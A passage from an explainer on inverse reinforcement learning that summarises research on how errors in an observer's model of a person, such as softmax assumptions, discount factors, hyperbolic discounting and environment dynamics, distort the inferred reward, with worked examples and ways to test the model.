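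An observer could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals both lead her to call. Her reasoning would show which goal she has, provided the observer could tell what each step referred to.

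The softmax model is a strong normative assumption. It fixes everything about the planner except β, which is why the observer can recover so much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong for people because it treats mistakes as random, when many are systematic. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept a related criticism of their own model, that a perfectly softmax learner would have to know the rewards exactly. They leave more realistic limits on human reasoning to future work.

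### Small errors about patience or the environment

With several states, the observer must also know the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that, for nearly any reasonable model of behaviour, an error in either means the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the errors in the inferred reward can be. Their distance between two rewards is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated rewards have a distance close to 0.5. If the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, unless actions have no effect on the next state.

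This happens for the same reason as when the runner's own γ changes, because shaping can make being fit worth any amount without affecting behaviour. Suppose the runner's γ is 0.5 but the observer assumes 0.6. The inferred reward for running is then too low by 0.1 times the extra value of being fit. This error is 0.2 under the fitness reward, but 20 under the reward that makes being fit worth 200 more than being unfit.

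Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these worst cases, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

An observer who is wrong about the environment can infer the reverse of the agent's preference. In an example adapted from earlier work, an agent on a slippery grid chooses "right" and is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The observer thinks the agent always moves straight, so it infers that the agent likes moving straight right. But the agent may get a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which makes its average reward for choosing "right" 1. On a grid that isn't slippery, it would rather go left. An observer who could see where the agent landed would quickly notice the slipping, so data can expose this error. The discount factor is harder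 to check, because the observer never sees how much weight the agent gives to the future.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can lead to almost the opposite reward, but this error does little harm. For example, a viewer who slightly prefers thrillers and one who slightly prefers comedies behave almost identically, although their rewards rank the genres in opposite orders. Neither cares much about the difference, so little is lost by mistaking one for the other. Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even if the rewards are required to be large, but then most of the reward consists of shaping and the part that affects behaviour is still small.

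### People who discount hyperbolically

With a discount factor γ, the relative weight of two future rewards doesn't change as they approach. Human behaviour often fits *hyperbolic discounting* better, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with the example of a gym.

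Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. Going home earns 0. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person wants to buy a membership and exercise. Once they have bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home.

There are three natural ways to model such a person. A *resolute* person exercises as planned. A *naïve* person buys the membership expecting to exercise, then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each.

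Suppose a naïve person makes softmax choices with β = 2. They buy a membership 88% of the time, but then exercise only 12% of the time. An observer who assumes ordinary discounting and knows that going home earns 0 would see little future value in a membership. To explain the purchases, the observer must conclude that buying has a reward of 1, when its true reward is −1. This happens whatever γ the observer assumes.

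Skalse and Abate study an observer who knows how the person discounts, and leave the effects of assuming the wrong kind of discounting to future work. Even for this observer, naïve and sophisticated softmax behaviour each determine the reward only up to a version of potential shaping. In almost any environment with a fixed end, this ambiguity is too large to predict behaviour under a discounting rule that gives the next step a different weight relative to the present. An observer who wanted to help the person by planning with consistent discounting would therefore not know which plan was best.

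### When a better model gives a better inference

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They measure the error in the observer's model as the KL divergence between the person's actual policy and the assumed one, and ask whether a small divergence guarantees a small error in the inferred reward.

In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. If actions are continuous, then for any set of recorded actions one can construct a person for whom this happens by slightly changing the person's behaviour at exactly those actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

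Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each choice probability is a sufficiently curved function of the reward parameters. If c measures the minimum curvature, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

For a softmax choice between two actions with a reward gap Δ, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), which also measures how informative a choice is. If Δ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and c is the smallest curvature over that range, the factor 2/c is about 4.8 at β = 2 and 440 at β = 10. The same small error in the model can therefore cause a much larger error in the inferred reward when the learner is decisive.

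The bound covers only the error caused by the wrong model, since it assumes the right model would have recovered the true reward from the same data. Hong and colleagues ran experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, using simulated biases and human data, and found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate object that squared error is a poor measure because doubling every reward produces a large error without changing any ranking. They also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the data best, since potential shaping usually yields others that fit equally well. These objections matter less for the film viewer, who has a single state and rewards with a known total, but they matter a great deal for the runner unless other information has already removed the shaping ambiguity.

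### Testing the softmax assumption

A converged learner's choices in a single environment cannot rule out the softmax model. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the softmax of some action values, and that some reward function produces those values. A good fit is therefore evidence for the model only if the observer has restricted the possible rewards.

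Changing the menu can test the softmax model. If the service withdraws documentaries, the model predicts that the odds of choosing a thriller over a comedy will stay at 2.7 to 1, so the viewer should choose thrillers 73% of the time. A viewer who treats comedies as the replacement for documentaries would still choose thrillers closer to 67% of the time. A thousand evenings of choices would be enough to distinguish the two.

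Changing the order of the menu can reveal a systematic bias. Suppose the viewer would choose thrillers 2.7 times as often as comedies if order had no effect, but the service always lists comedies first, which multiplies their odds of being chosen by 2.7. The viewer would then choose the two equally often, and the observer would infer that they are equally good. Shuffling the list would let the observer discover the mistake and measure the bias. An observer who cannot change the menu has to wait for it to change, for example when films leave the catalogue.
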